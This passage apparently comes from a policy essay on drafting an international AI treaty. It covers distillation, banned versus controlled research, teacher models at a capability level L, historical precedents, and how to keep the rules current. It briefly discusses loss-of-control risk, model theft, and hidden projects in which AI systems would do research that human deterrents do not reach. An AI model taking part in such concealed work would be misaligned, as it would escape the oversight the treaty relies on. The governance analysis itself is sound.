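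A more useful objection for a treaty drafter is that nobody knows how much distillation adds to the danger. Sokhansanj asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, to find out before Congress passes stronger rules. The center could study whether distillation makes models better at dangerous tasks, whether safeguards survive it, and whether people could already get the same help from open models. The last question matters most for a rule meant to limit diffusion. If published models are already at L, anyone with the hardware is in N(L), and restricting distillation up to that level achieves very little.

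Sokhansanj would wait for the evidence before adopting stronger rules. Waiting is reasonable if a mistake can be corrected, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. A drafter who thinks L is close could ask for the study and restrict distillation from the strongest models in the meantime.

Someone worried only about the frontier might want rivals to keep distilling. Lambert relays investor Kevin Xu's argument that companies that depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. If that is right, a ban on distillation could push followers into original research, which is more likely than distillation to raise F. This argument is weaker under a treaty that also restricts original research.

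Broad restrictions on knowledge have failed before. In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, so the law professor Peter Junger could not have taught his course on the subject to foreign students. According to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, the government dropped most of the restrictions on retail and open-source encryption in 2000, and Junger won his court case later that year. Only one country had imposed those restrictions, and encryption was useful to every bank and online shop. A treaty that included China would leave researchers fewer countries to move to, but it would meet the same resistance if it covered techniques that ordinary businesses use every day.

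### Combining the two aims

Both MIRI drafts divide restricted research into banned and controlled work but give no test for telling them apart. Regulators could base a test on the two aims. They could ban research that would raise the capped frontier, because a single developer could cause a loss of control. They could control research that only spreads existing capabilities, because the risk of misuse usually rises more gradually with each new holder, and monitoring gives the authorities time to respond. Regulators would then ban the optimiser, the dataset and the large-scale method, and control distillation, compression and chip design. The medical model and the interpretability study would need no permission.

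This would match the penalties to the danger better than a single category, but controlled research would still be a very large category. In Scher and colleagues' draft, governments must monitor all controlled research and make it available to the treaty's Research Controls division. If that included every improvement in compression, the division would receive a great many reports from people trying to make a chatbot run faster. It would also collect the best methods for spreading AI, which would attract thieves.

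Regulators could avoid most of this by applying the diffusion-focused rule only to work that uses a model at or above L. The rule would not cover distilling or compressing a weaker model. A company would need approval to distil a model at L, and it could not publish the result. Most of the academics and small companies that Lambert and Toner want to protect would never have to deal with the regulators.

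Biologists took a similar approach at the Asilomar conference in 1975, where they agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. Scher and colleagues note that the guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. A biologist could tell from an experiment's inputs whether it was forbidden, without having to predict the result. A rule about teachers at L would work the same way, provided that the treaty body published a list of those teachers.

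This approach handles methods poorly, because a method has no capability level. A student could develop a better distillation method using only weak models and publish it legally, which could help someone else distil a model at L. A treaty could accept this gap because few people have access to a teacher model at L and regulators are watching those who do. Or it could also control general research on distillation, which would bring back most of the burden on research. Accepting the gap seems reasonable while strong models stay closed, but it would become much more dangerous after a theft or leak.

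L would also have to change. If software companies used strong models to fix the flaws in their products, a level that was once dangerous for hacking might become safe, and regulators could raise L. A level that is dangerous for biological weapons might never become safe. One level for each danger would be more accurate than a single L, but every level would need its own tests and list of models.

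### Keeping the definition up to date

Treaty drafters cannot foresee which methods will matter in ten years, so someone must be able to change the rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal, acknowledged that its compute thresholds were imperfect and would have to fall as algorithms improved. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration makes day-to-day decisions about which nuclear information is secret, and Scher and colleagues want their Research Controls division to do the same for AI. Researchers could ask the division whether a project was allowed before starting it.

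Changing the list of banned research could spread knowledge. If regulators discovered that an obscure technique made training ten times cheaper and then banned it by name, they would reveal that it worked. They could keep the ban secret, but developers can't obey a rule they haven't seen. They could ban a whole family of techniques to hide the important one, but that would restrict more harmless work. The whitelist in the November draft partly avoids the problem because it lists only what developers may use in monitored runs, so outsiders can't tell whether an unlisted method is dangerous or just hasn't been approved yet.

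The body would also face pressure from companies arguing that their own projects were narrow and from governments wanting exceptions for their armed forces. It could limit this pressure by committing in advance to review the rules after specific events, such as an unexplained capability gain in a permitted model or the release of an open model near L. A member state that wanted to keep the rules unchanged would then have to explain why.

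Some researchers doubt that any such rule can last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, and that it may be more feasible to channel AI development than to restrict it. How long that takes depends partly on how much research continues. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gap in compute that would otherwise close in about four years would last at least 40 years, or at least 11 years on the fastest estimate of catch-up progress.

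Progress might not slow in proportion, because the people who carried on illegally could be unusually able or have a government behind them. The guess also mostly concerns human researchers. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the work by the time any agreement takes effect, and the threat of prison would not deter those systems. It might deter the people running them, but a hidden project would need far fewer people.
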